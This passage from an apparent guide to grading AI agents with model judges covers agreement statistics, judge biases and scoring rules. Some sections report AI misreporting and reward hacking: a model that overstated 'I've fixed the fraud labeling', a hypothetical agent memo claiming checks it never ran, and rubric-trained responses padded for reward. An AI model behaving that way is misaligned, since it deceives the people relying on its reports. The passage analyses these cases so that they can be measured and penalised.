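Some benchmarks divide the record of a run instead of the rubric. Jang and colleagues compared two judges on 128 human-graded attempts at iOSWorld's phone tasks. One judge saw the whole run in a single call. The other saw one screenshot at a time, along with the agent's action and reasoning at that step, and a criterion counted as met if this judge accepted it at any step.

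| | Whole run | Each screenshot, best result kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with people, task success | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa with people, single criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| False passes among 1,094 criteria | 79 | 188 |

The screenshot judge gave an average score of 0.83, while people gave 0.70. Keeping the best result makes it too lenient because each step is another chance for a false pass. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an unmet criterion on 1% of screenshots. Over a run of 34 steps, the chance of at least one false pass is

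$$1 - 0.99^{34} \approx 0.29$$

if the errors are independent. Neighbouring screenshots look alike, so the true figure would be lower, but the errors still accumulate, and no later step can cancel them. If an agent books a table and then cancels it by mistake, the screenshot of the booking still earns the credit. The agent's reasoning may add to the problem, since a judge can mistake a plan for a finished action.

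The method reduces false fails from 69 to about 20, judging by the published accuracy, because the judge is less likely to overlook a detail in a single image. If runs are too long for one call, a builder could collect evidence from the screenshots, then have a judge decide each criterion after seeing all of that evidence in order.

### Prompt wording, repeated runs and the choice of model

Tkachenko and colleagues tested four judge models on more than 3,400 verdicts from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks that experts had graded. They used ProfBench's prompt and one of their own that requires a one-word answer. The models' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, ranged only from 0.533 to 0.582. With the one-word prompt, the inexpensive GPT-5 mini scored 0.581, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

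GPT-5 mini was also very consistent. Its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs, so running it again would not remove most of its disagreements with the experts. On a subset of 367 criteria, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts more (kappa 0.455) than people without the relevant expertise did (0.281).

Wording mattered more in RuVerBench, which tested a strict prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence. On coding records, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points. The same prompt can help one judge and hurt another, so the builder should test it again after changing the model.

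The choice of model had a large effect in iOSWorld. Six models graded the same 128 attempts, and their agreement with human graders ranged from a kappa of 0.51 to 0.79. GPT-5.4 had the lowest agreement, though it is larger than the benchmark's usual judge, GPT-5.4 mini. It wrongly passed one attempt and wrongly failed 27, so it passed 20% of the attempts, while the smaller model passed 39%. The error counts imply that people passed 41%, so a builder who chose the larger model without testing it would have roughly halved the agent's score.

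Repeated runs help only with unstable verdicts. If a judge is right about an item with probability *p*, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For *p* = 0.8, this is about 0.90. For *p* = 0.3, it is 0.22, so voting makes the judge worse on items it usually gets wrong. In RuVerBench, most of the benefit came with three to five votes. Five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on coding records by 4.3 points, but no judge gained more than 1.1 points on research answers. GPT-OSS-120B was 3.6 points worse on coding records with nine votes than with one.

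A panel of different models should correct more errors than repeated votes by one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar accuracy in RuVerBench, but on average their errors overlapped by only 16% on research and 21% on coding.

### Preference for a model's own work

Judges also tend to favour work by the same model or its relatives. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this where code had already established the right verdicts. They turned IFEval's instructions and the unit tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, into yes/no criteria. Twelve models then graded one another's work and their own. For each judge, the researchers calculated

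$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{false pass rate on its own work}}{\text{average false pass rate on unrelated models' work}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient towards every model has a ratio of 1. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 reached about 20. GPT-5's high ratio is less worrying because it was right 97% of the time and rarely passed other models' faulty work. Some of the effect may also arise because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code misunderstands it again when grading. On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

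On HealthBench, where a program can't check the verdicts, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. Self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. The bias affected criteria that deduct points more than those that add them, and criteria about communication more than those about accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick, however, judged its own replies more harshly than other models' replies.

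Lin found no preference for related models on the exam questions. The official answers may explain this, because a judge that can compare a response with the correct answer is less free to favour a related model. But Lin tested only two model families on 24 questions and could have missed a small bias.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote the work does little to stop a judge from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing the names slightly reduced this bias, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it.

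On IFEval, a majority vote by a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as its members, though some bias remained. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a developer whose models aren't being compared, but this is difficult when a benchmark includes models from every major developer.

A builder can also check whether a judge favours its own company's models by regrading some attempts with another company's model. iOSWorld's usual judge comes from OpenAI, and a Gemini judge gave OpenAI's agents pass rates 3 points higher on average. The Gemini judge was stricter on Claude Opus 4.6's attempts, so general leniency doesn't explain the difference. There is no sign that the OpenAI judge favoured OpenAI's agents.

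Favouritism by a judge is most likely to change a ranking when scores are close. In ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol grades all the attempts that need a judge, including its own, and the three leading models are within 1.1 points of one another. A bias half the size of GPT-5's on HealthBench could reorder them. In sudo L7, the two OpenAI models rank below three Claude models, so favouritism by the OpenAI judge can't have decided the top three places. It could have affected the order just below them, where GPT-6.1 Sol leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 1.7 points.

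### Preference for longer answers

Longer answers often score higher, sometimes because of the rubric rather than the judge. Many criteria only require a response to mention something, and a longer response has more chances to do so. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards for meeting rubric criteria, whose responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with whether responses met criteria that require something to be absent. The judge may have scored each criterion correctly while the rubric as a whole rewarded padding.

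*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two tests to separate a judge's bias towards length from real differences in quality. One adds filler to a response, and the other cuts part of it off. A judge that rewards only length will choose the longer version in both tests, while a good judge will choose the complete response over the shortened one but give no credit for filler. Three of the five judges favoured padded responses, although they usually chose the complete version in the other test. A Claude model slightly preferred the responses without filler. These judges compared pairs of responses, so the bias may be smaller when a judge answers yes/no questions.

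Lin did not find that judges using a rubric rewarded length in itself. Length and score had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 among answers to the same question, but the pattern didn't hold when Lin compared the models that wrote the answers. The correlation alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that the judges were rewarding length.

One countermeasure is to adjust scores for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lowers the scores of responses longer than a reference length and raises those of shorter ones. The reference is the median length of ten models' responses, which was 1,151 characters for the benchmark's standardised cases. A response with a safety-critical error stays at zero however short it is. The adjustment discourages padding, but it also penalises responses that need to be longer, and the reference depends on which models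 the researchers included.

For the invoice task, the builder can run both tests on the rubric. The builder takes two copies of a good memo, adds three paragraphs of repetition to the end of one, and removes the recommended next step from the other. The padded memo shouldn't pass any new criteria, and the removal should change only the verdict on the next step. If the padded memo gains a pass, the judge's reason will often show whether the criterion or the judge needs correcting.

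## Measuring whether graders agree

Benchmark builders often cite a single agreement figure, such as a kappa of 0.9, as evidence that a judge is reliable. Readers need to know whose verdicts the builders compared before relying on that figure.

### Four comparisons

| Comparison | What high agreement shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A judge with itself | The judge repeats its verdicts | Whether the verdicts are right |
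| Judges with each other | The grade depends little on the choice of judge | Whether the judges share a mistake |
| People with each other | Experts apply the criteria in the same way | Whether a model applies them that way too |
| A judge with people | The judge can stand in for those people on similar work | Whether the people were right, and how the judge does on other work |

SWE Atlas reports figures for three of the four. To compare a judge with itself, Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers about codebases five times. All five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of items, and the average kappa between pairs of runs was 0.983.

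They then compared three newer judges with each other over 1,306 verdicts. Kappa was 0.739 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 0.746 between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.837 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. So switching judges probably changes many more verdicts than rerunning the same one.

The team collected human verdicts on 200 rubric items from all three kinds of task to compare with the models' verdicts. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's judge.

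The choice of Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 rests on a small difference. If half of the 200 verdicts were yes and all were independent, the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.88 would run from about 0.81 to 0.95. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 also wrote the responses, so each judge graded some of its own work. Because Raghavendra and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with each other, we can't tell whether a judge with a kappa of 0.88 agrees with an expert as well as a second expert would.

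### Macro F1

Many studies report macro F1 alongside kappa or instead of it. F1 measures agreement on one kind of verdict:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{items to which both graders gave this verdict}}{\text{items to which A gave it} + \text{items to which B gave it}}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Suppose an expert and a judge grade the same 100 items:

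| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: met** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| **Expert: not met** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

For "met", F1 is 2 × 76 / (80 + 84) = 0.93. For "not met", it is 2 × 12 / (20 + 16) = 0.67. Macro F1, the mean of these scores, is therefore 0.80, although the two graders agree on 88% of items. Macro F1 is lower because the judge is weak at finding unmet criteria, which are too rare to affect the percentage much.

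If an expert marks 80% of criteria as "met", a judge that passes everything will agree with the expert 80% of the time. Its macro F1 will be 0.44, the average of 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", but its kappa will be 0. A macro F1 of 0.7 is therefore less impressive than a kappa of 0.7.

The agreement score can also depend on whether researchers average by report or pool all the verdicts. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports, has 3,695 human-reviewed verdicts on 12 reports. It calculates macro F1 for each report and then averages the 12 results, so a report with few criteria counts as much as one with many. Pooling the verdicts could give a different score for the same judge.

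### More than two graders

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders. With three or more, a builder can publish a kappa for every pair and a single agreement figure for the group. The pairwise kappas make it easy to see if one grader disagrees with the others.

Fleiss's kappa suits a group in which every item has the same number of verdicts. It takes the share of grader pairs that agree on each item, averages this over the items, and corrects for chance using the group's overall share of yes verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

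$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha allows for missing verdicts, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. *Agreement Without Alignment* uses it for five judges because some verdicts were missing and some scales had more than two levels. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that the two statistics are nearly identical for complete sets of yes/no verdicts, so the choice hardly matters in that case.

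A group statistic can also be used to test a model judge by substituting the model for one human grader. *DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on AI-written literature surveys, reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.658 for its human experts. Replacing one expert with the model judge lowered kappa only to 0.640, while replacing the expert with random verdicts lowered it much more.

### How judges can agree and all be wrong

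One of HealthBench's criteria is met only if a reply does *not* ask the user for more information. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a trial in which the reply contained only questions to the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked the criterion as met. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the reply failed, but its verdict was the opposite, probably because the criterion is worded as a negative.

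Repeating the run would probably not have exposed the error, because Haiku's verdicts essentially never changed when the researchers had it grade a sample of HealthBench items three times. Adding the second judge didn't expose the error either, since it made the same mistake.

Such shared mistakes are common among accurate judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better response was known. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, so using judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors.

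A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For three judges with ρ = 0.56, the result is 1.4. This number describes how much new information the extra judges add, but it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

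Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. People were divided on many of these questions, so some of the errors are minority opinions.

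When grading requires judgment, models can also agree with each other about something people don't care about. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, model judges and people scored how natural answers in Indian languages sounded. The correlation was 0.36 between two judges and 0.36 between two people, but 0.21 between a judge and a person. The judges were partly measuring something different from what the people measured.

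Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning. In FinResearchBench II, Luan and colleagues found that the analysts disagreed on 60% of the items on which the models disagreed, compared with 17% of the other items.

### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

HealthBench includes an unusually large set of human verdicts for testing a model grader, with 186 physicians giving 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 pairs of a reply and one of the benchmark's 34 consensus criteria. GPT-4.1, OpenAI's grader in 2025, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, about as high as the physicians reached against each other.

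Later judges haven't clearly done better. On a sample of the same data, the panel of five judges in *Agreement Without Alignment* reached 0.681, though three were small models and most ran with little or no reasoning. Inspect Evals tried three inexpensive judges on HealthBench's physician verdicts and found no significant difference. The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, which limits how well any judge can match them.

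*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* divides the variation in physicians' "met" and "not met" verdicts into three parts. The physician accounts for 2.4% of the variation, the criterion for 15.8%, and the individual case for the remaining 81.8%. Differences in how strict physicians are therefore explain little of the disagreement. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

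The 81.8% is the share of variation in verdicts that comes from the case, not the share of disagreement. Some of that variation should exist, because good replies meet criteria that poor ones miss. The rest mixes real differences of opinion about a case with slips and changes of mind, which the data can't separate because no physician graded the same case twice.

The study did find two conditions under which physicians disagreed more. One was when the reply was borderline. They disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates (below half), but on only 1.9% where the pass rate was above 94%. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since two physicians who split over a case produce a pass rate of 50%. Correcting for this made the effect much weaker but did not eliminate it.

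Physicians also disagreed more when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing. They disagreed on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% when the conversation contained no uncertainty (2.55 times the odds). With genuine medical uncertainty alone, the rate was 13.4%. A separate label for insufficient context was associated with a smaller increase in disagreement, from 25.8% to 35.3% (1.56 times the odds), so the larger increase shouldn't be attributed to missing context alone.

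### What this means for rewriting criteria

When experts disagree about a criterion, the HealthBench results suggest examining the case before rewriting the criterion. If a patient asks about a dose without mentioning kidney disease, one physician may assume healthy kidneys and another may not, and clearer wording in the rubric won't settle which assumption is right. The benchmark's builder can resolve this by adding the missing fact to the conversation, unless the benchmark is meant to test whether the model asks for it. For borderline replies, the builder can add to the grader's notes one example that meets the criterion and one that doesn't.

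Differences between criteria explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* used a model to clarify the five criteria that divided the judges most. Agreement among the judges didn't detectably improve on HealthBench, and macro F1 against physicians fell by 0.023, a drop that could be chance.

A new rubric is likely to have more to gain from better wording than HealthBench did. OpenAI selected HealthBench's consensus criteria because physicians agreed on them, so the worst wording was probably gone already. The 3.6–6.9% also measures only how much the criteria differ from one another. If all 34 were equally vague, the criterion would explain none of the variation, yet rewriting all of them could still help.

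### Comparing a judge with a second expert

The HealthBench result shows why a judge's agreement with people means little unless we also know how well people agree with each other. Four other studies report both figures, including *DeepSurvey* and the work by Luan and colleagues. The other two are *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how chatbots respond to users who disagree with them.

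| Source | Kappa, people with each other | Kappa, judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 |
| *DeepSurvey* | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Luan and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The judges in *BLUEX v2* and *FinResearchBench II* agree with people about equally well. However, the *BLUEX v2* judge clearly agrees with a person less than a second person does, while the *FinResearchBench II* judge appears to agree more. In the study of chatbots, people agree little with the judge or with each other, so clarifying the categories would probably help more than replacing the judge.

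A judge can agree with each person more often than people agree with each other, even if it has no special insight. Suppose two people are each right 85% of the time and a judge is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The two people agree on 74.5% of items, while the judge agrees with each of them on 81.5%. Human agreement is therefore a useful benchmark for a judge but not an upper limit.

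The comparison is fair only if the judge and the second person are measured against the same standard. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the correlation between two people on one criterion was 0.47. Judges reached 0.42 against a single person but 0.52 against the average of three, because averaging removes some of the people's random error. A builder who compared the 0.52 with the 0.47 would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than a person.

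### The human-label study for sudo L7

In sudo L7, Heiner and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing everyone with the same reference engineer. A second engineer repeated the labelling on five of the study's 14 tasks without seeing the first engineer's labels.

| Compared with the reference engineer | Same verdict on 293 criteria (95% interval) | Same preferred attempt, out of 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
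| Second engineer | 85% (78–92%) | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% (79–90%) | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% (80–91%) | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% (78–93%) | 9 |

The three models matched the reference engineer as often as the second engineer did. However, when all three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before they confirmed or overturned it. People tend to accept a suggestion in doubtful cases, so this could have raised both the models' agreement with the engineers and the engineers' agreement with each other. We can't tell which effect was larger.

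The table doesn't include GPT-6 Sol, the benchmark's judge. Heiner and colleagues chose it after an internal comparison that included these human labels. They found it on par with frontier models at a much lower price, but they don't publish its agreement figures. The study is evidence that a current model can grade such criteria, but it gives only indirect evidence about GPT-6 Sol, which produced the published scores.

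The study also doesn't report what share of the criteria the engineers passed, so 85% agreement could mean a kappa of 0.70 if they passed half, or 0.53 if they passed 80%. The intervals are so wide that a judge could be several points worse than a second engineer without the study detecting it.

### Agreement on items and on whole pieces of work

GPT-6 Astra had 9 matching preferences and Gemini 4 Argon had 14, but the gap could be due to chance (a paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.06). Even so, there are good reasons why agreement on items might not carry over to whole attempts.

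One reason is that a single gating criterion can decide the result, and sudo L7 has about six per task. If a judge and an engineer agree on each criterion 86% of the time, independently of the others, they will agree on all six only about 40% of the time, although they will agree on the final result more often than that. Another reason is that an expert comparing two attempts may give weight to something that no criterion covers.

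Modest agreement on single items can also be enough for ranking models. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, the judge agreed with three legal experts on 79% of items (kappa 0.59), yet it ranked the tested models much as the experts did. Random errors on single items tend to cancel out over many tasks. A builder should therefore measure agreement on whatever people will use, whether single criteria, passes and fails, or a ranking of models.

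### AgencyBench's kappa of 0.93

AgencyBench reports one of the highest published figures for agreement between a model judge and human graders. Li and colleagues had four experts independently score 50 tasks against the rubrics, and found a kappa of 0.93 between the human and model scores. Both used a 0 to 10 scale rather than yes/no verdicts, and the paper doesn't specify which kind of kappa the team calculated.

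The choice between ordinary and quadratic weighted kappa could make a large difference. Suppose the experts give scores of 0 to 9 equally often and the judge always gives exactly one point more. Ordinary kappa counts every pair as a disagreement and is −0.10. For the same scores, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.94, because it penalises small differences much less than large ones.

It is also unclear how Li and colleagues combined the four experts' scores. If they averaged them, the judge had an easier target than a fifth expert would have had. They don't report how well the experts agreed with one another, or give separate results for the judge that reads code and the judge that looks at screenshots. The 0.93 isn't comparable to SWE Atlas's 0.88, which concerns single yes/no verdicts, but none of this shows that the judges are bad.

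### Designing an agreement study

A builder planning a new study can avoid most of these problems with the following steps.

1. **Fix the judge and the rubric.** *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning the judge on data that is separate from the human-labelled sample. Otherwise the study measures how well the prompt fits those particular items.
2. **Draw the sample at random, from many tasks.** Studies often use whatever items are convenient and don't justify the number, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes. The attempts should come from several systems with high, middling and low pass rates, because a sample of excellent work contains few unmet criteria. To estimate a false pass rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points, the builder needs roughly 80 items that experts consider unmet. If the builder deliberately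 picks extra failures, the analysis has to weight them back to their normal share.
3. **Have two experts label the items blind.** They should receive the same evidence and instructions as the judge, but not its verdicts, each other's verdicts or the name of the system. If this costs too much, a second expert can label part of the sample. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second labelled 100 of them.
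4. **Calculate agreement before settling disputes.** Discussion removes the disagreement that the study is supposed to measure. Afterwards, the experts settle each disputed item and record whether the cause was a slip, unclear wording or missing evidence. They should also be able to conclude that both verdicts are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* warns against forcing such items into a single correct label.
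5. **Allow for items that share a task.** One confusing task can produce a dozen disagreements. The usual solution is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with replacement, and recalculates the agreement each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The fifth step matters most when a study has many verdicts but few tasks. If the 293 verdicts in the sudo L7 study were independent, the margin of error at 85% would be about 4 percentage points. If the verdicts within each task were perfectly correlated, the study would have only five independent observations, and the margin would be about 31 points. The published margins of 5.5 to 7.5 points suggest that the calculation allowed for some dependence, but five tasks are too few to estimate that dependence well. As with the expert review of GameEngineBench, the same labelling time is better used on more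 tasks.

The published results should include the raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure such as kappa for each pair of graders, and the full two-by-two table of verdicts. Raw agreement can mislead on its own. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports several cases where it was high and the chance-corrected figure was near zero. The table shows whether a judge is too lenient, like the one in *BLUEX v2*, or too strict, like those in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, which kappa alone doesn't show. Rao and Callison-Burch add to this list the scale, the treatment of ties and of "cannot assess" verdicts, the share of items that got a verdict, and the level of averaging. Readers also need to know the number of tasks, the judge's exact version and prompt, and what the human graders could see.

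### The procedure applied to the invoice memos

Suppose the company has 40 reconciliation tasks like the invoice task, each with the same seven memo requirements. The builder collects one attempt at each task, using four AI agents of different ability for ten tasks each. Two accountants, A and B, and the judge each grade all 280 items blind.

| Pair | Same verdict | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
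| A and B | 252 of 280 | 90.0% | 0.75 |
| Judge and A | 245 of 280 | 87.5% | 0.66 |
| Judge and B | 241 of 280 | 86.1% | 0.63 |

The judge agrees with each accountant slightly less than they agree with each other. The accountants then discuss their 28 disputes. They settle 24, half as met and half as not met, and decide that both verdicts are reasonable on the other four. This leaves 276 items with an agreed answer:

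| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountants: met** | 194 | 8 |
| **Accountants: not met** | 22 | 52 |

The judge is right on 89% of these, with a macro F1 of 0.85. The margin of error for the 89% is about 4 percentage points if the items are independent, and about 10 if the judge gets either all of a task's items right or all of them wrong. A cluster bootstrap would normally give a margin between those two.

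The table shows a problem that the percentages hide. The judge wrongly fails 4% of the met requirements (8 of 202) but wrongly passes 30% of the unmet ones (22 of 74). Because of this, it flatters weak agents more than strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes using such error rates to correct a judge's scores. The standard correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{judged rate} - \text{false pass rate}}{1 - \text{false fail rate} - \text{false pass rate}}$$

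If the judge passes one agent on 85% of requirements and another on 50%, the corrected rates are about 83% and 31%, so the corrected gap is about 52 points instead of 35. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every agent, which the builder can check only roughly with ten memos from each.

The builder also counts the errors by requirement and finds that 13 of the 22 false passes concern requirement 10, which is that the memo claims only checks the agent made. In most of these, the judge accepted the memo's description of the work. The builder therefore tells the judge to cite the command in the transcript that carried out each check, and has the accountants label memos from new tasks to see whether the change worked.

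## Turning checks and criteria into one score

Grading an attempt at the invoice task produces twelve verdicts, five from code and seven from the judge. To compare AI systems, the builder needs a rule that turns these verdicts into one score. Different rules can rank the same attempts differently, even when every verdict is right.

### The main rules

In the formulas below, y_i is 1 if the attempt meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't, w_i is the number of points for that requirement, and G is the set of gating requirements.

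The strictest rule passes an attempt only if it meets everything:

$$S = \prod_{i} y_i$$

The product is 1 if every y_i is 1 and 0 if any y_i is 0. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday errands, uses this rule.

FrontierCode first looks at the gating criteria, which it calls blockers, and then adds up points:

$$S = \left(\prod_{i \in G} y_i\right) \times \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A solution that clears every blocker receives a score equal to the share of points it earned, so the score can separate an adequate solution from an excellent one. Lu and colleagues also publish the share of solutions that clear every blocker. Readers need both figures because a model can reach the same average score with a few excellent solutions or a larger number of mediocre ones.

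sudo L7 uses only the first part of that formula, so criteria that don't gate have no effect on the result.

HealthBench has no gates. Its criteria carry between −10 and 10 points, and a reply's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here z_i is 1 if criterion i describes the reply. A criterion may be a merit or a fault, and a reply with many faults can score below zero.

Researchers handle these negative scores in different ways. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages the scores from all conversations, then raises the average to 0 if it is negative. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. If a model scores 0.8 on one conversation and −0.4 on another, the first method gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.4. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, leaves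 negative scores as they are, on the grounds that a wrong answer with added fabrications is worse than an unhelpful one, a distinction that is lost when each negative score is raised to 0.

A benchmark can also keep code and rubric apart. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, tested agents on 200 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions. They publish the share of code checks passed (P), the judge's weighted score for the quality of the files (J), and a combination of the two:

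$$F = 0.3P + 0.7J$$

In ShellBench, 26,151 attempts met every correctness criterion, but 2,589 of them (9.9%) failed a safety criterion, such as withholding private information. A single pass rate doesn't show how many failures were of this kind.

### Three attempts at the invoice task

Suppose the company's accountants choose five gating requirements and assign points as shown below. Three agents then attempt the task.

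| | Requirement | Points | Gating | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workbook opens | 1 | | Met | Met | Met |
| 2 | Totals match the records | 3 | Yes | Met | Met | Met |
| 3 | No duplicates | 1 | | Met | Met | Met |
| 4 | Live formulas | 2 | | Met | Met | **Missed** |
| 5 | Source files unchanged | 2 | Yes | Met | Met | Met |
| 6 | Names the unpaid invoices | 3 | Yes | Met | Met | Met |
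| 7 | Correct unpaid total | 3 | Yes | **Missed** | Met | Met |
| 8 | Explains the largest mismatch | 2 | | Met | **Missed** | Met |
| 9 | Recommends a next step | 1 | | Met | **Missed** | Met |
| 10 | No false claims about checks | 5 | Yes | Met | Met | **Missed** |
| 11 | Suits the finance director | 1 | | Met | **Missed** | Met |
| 12 | Main point first | 1 | | Met | **Missed** | Met |

Attempt A is excellent except that its memo gives the unpaid total as £43,100 instead of £41,300. Attempt B has the right figures and a poor memo. Attempt C reads well, but its memo describes checks that the agent never made, and its totals are typed in.

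| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 92% | 67% | 83% | A, C, B |
| All must pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | All tied |
| Gating requirements, then points | 0% | 80% | 0% | B, then A and C tied |
| Gating requirements only | Fail | Pass | Fail | B, then A and C tied |
| Points, with 5 deducted for a false claim | 85% | 75% | 65% | A, B, C |
| Code score | 100% | 100% | 80% | A and B tied, then C |
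| Rubric score | 86% | 43% | 86% | A and C tied, then B |
| 30% code, 70% rubric | 90% | 60% | 84% | A, C, B |

Under the rule with a deduction, meeting requirement 10 earns no points, so the maximum score is 20, all from the other requirements. Attempt B earns 15 of those points.

Attempt A comes first or joint first under every average, although a director who relied on it would set aside £1,800 too much. Attempt B is the only one that the director could act on safely. If an accountant will check and correct every figure, attempt A may still be the most useful, because it needs only one correction. The builder therefore has to decide how people will use the work before choosing a rule.

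### Choosing what gates

In sudo L7, 374 of the 1,287 criteria gate. Of these, 203 (54%) don't concern functional correctness (whether the requested feature works). Most of the 203 concern whether the agent checked its work, questioned a bad assumption, communicated clearly, reported truthfully or followed through. Only 90 criteria concern truthful reporting, but 66 of them gate, and those 66 are spread across 48 of the 60 tasks.

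These gates can decide a comparison. In one task, the user wants trustworthy fraud labels in a dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the data than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when it knew problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed and what it couldn't fix without the real data. Heiner and colleagues defend this strictness by comparing models with human coworkers, arguing that one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest of a person's report.

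If an attempt must pass every check and criterion, a minor fault lowers its score as much as a serious one. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files behind its decision. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the required files, and they got the same grade as an attempt that sent the group to a restaurant closed for a private event. The user had asked for the file names, so the criterion is fair, but that doesn't settle whether it should outweigh the choice of restaurant.

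A builder can count how often each gate is the only reason a response fails. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) did this for a rule that requires at least 80% on a set of verifiers and a minimum score on each of several rubrics. Twelve responses were rejected because of a single rubric, and it was the same rubric for five of them. If one gate causes most of the failures, the experts should confirm that failing it alone is enough reason to reject a response.

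### How grading errors accumulate

A strict rule also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a correct attempt faces n required items and each has an independent chance f of a false fail, the attempt passes with probability

$$(1 - f)^n$$

With 17 required items and a 5% chance of a false fail on each, correct work passes only 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%, of the time. Reducing the false fail rate to 1% raises the pass rate to about 84%.

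A judge's errors are rarely independent, and how often correct work passes depends on how many of them share a cause. If a damaged screenshot makes the judge fail all 17 items in 5% of attempts, and the judge makes no other errors, correct work passes 95% of the time. If about half of the false fails come from such shared causes and the rest are independent, it passes about 63% of the time.

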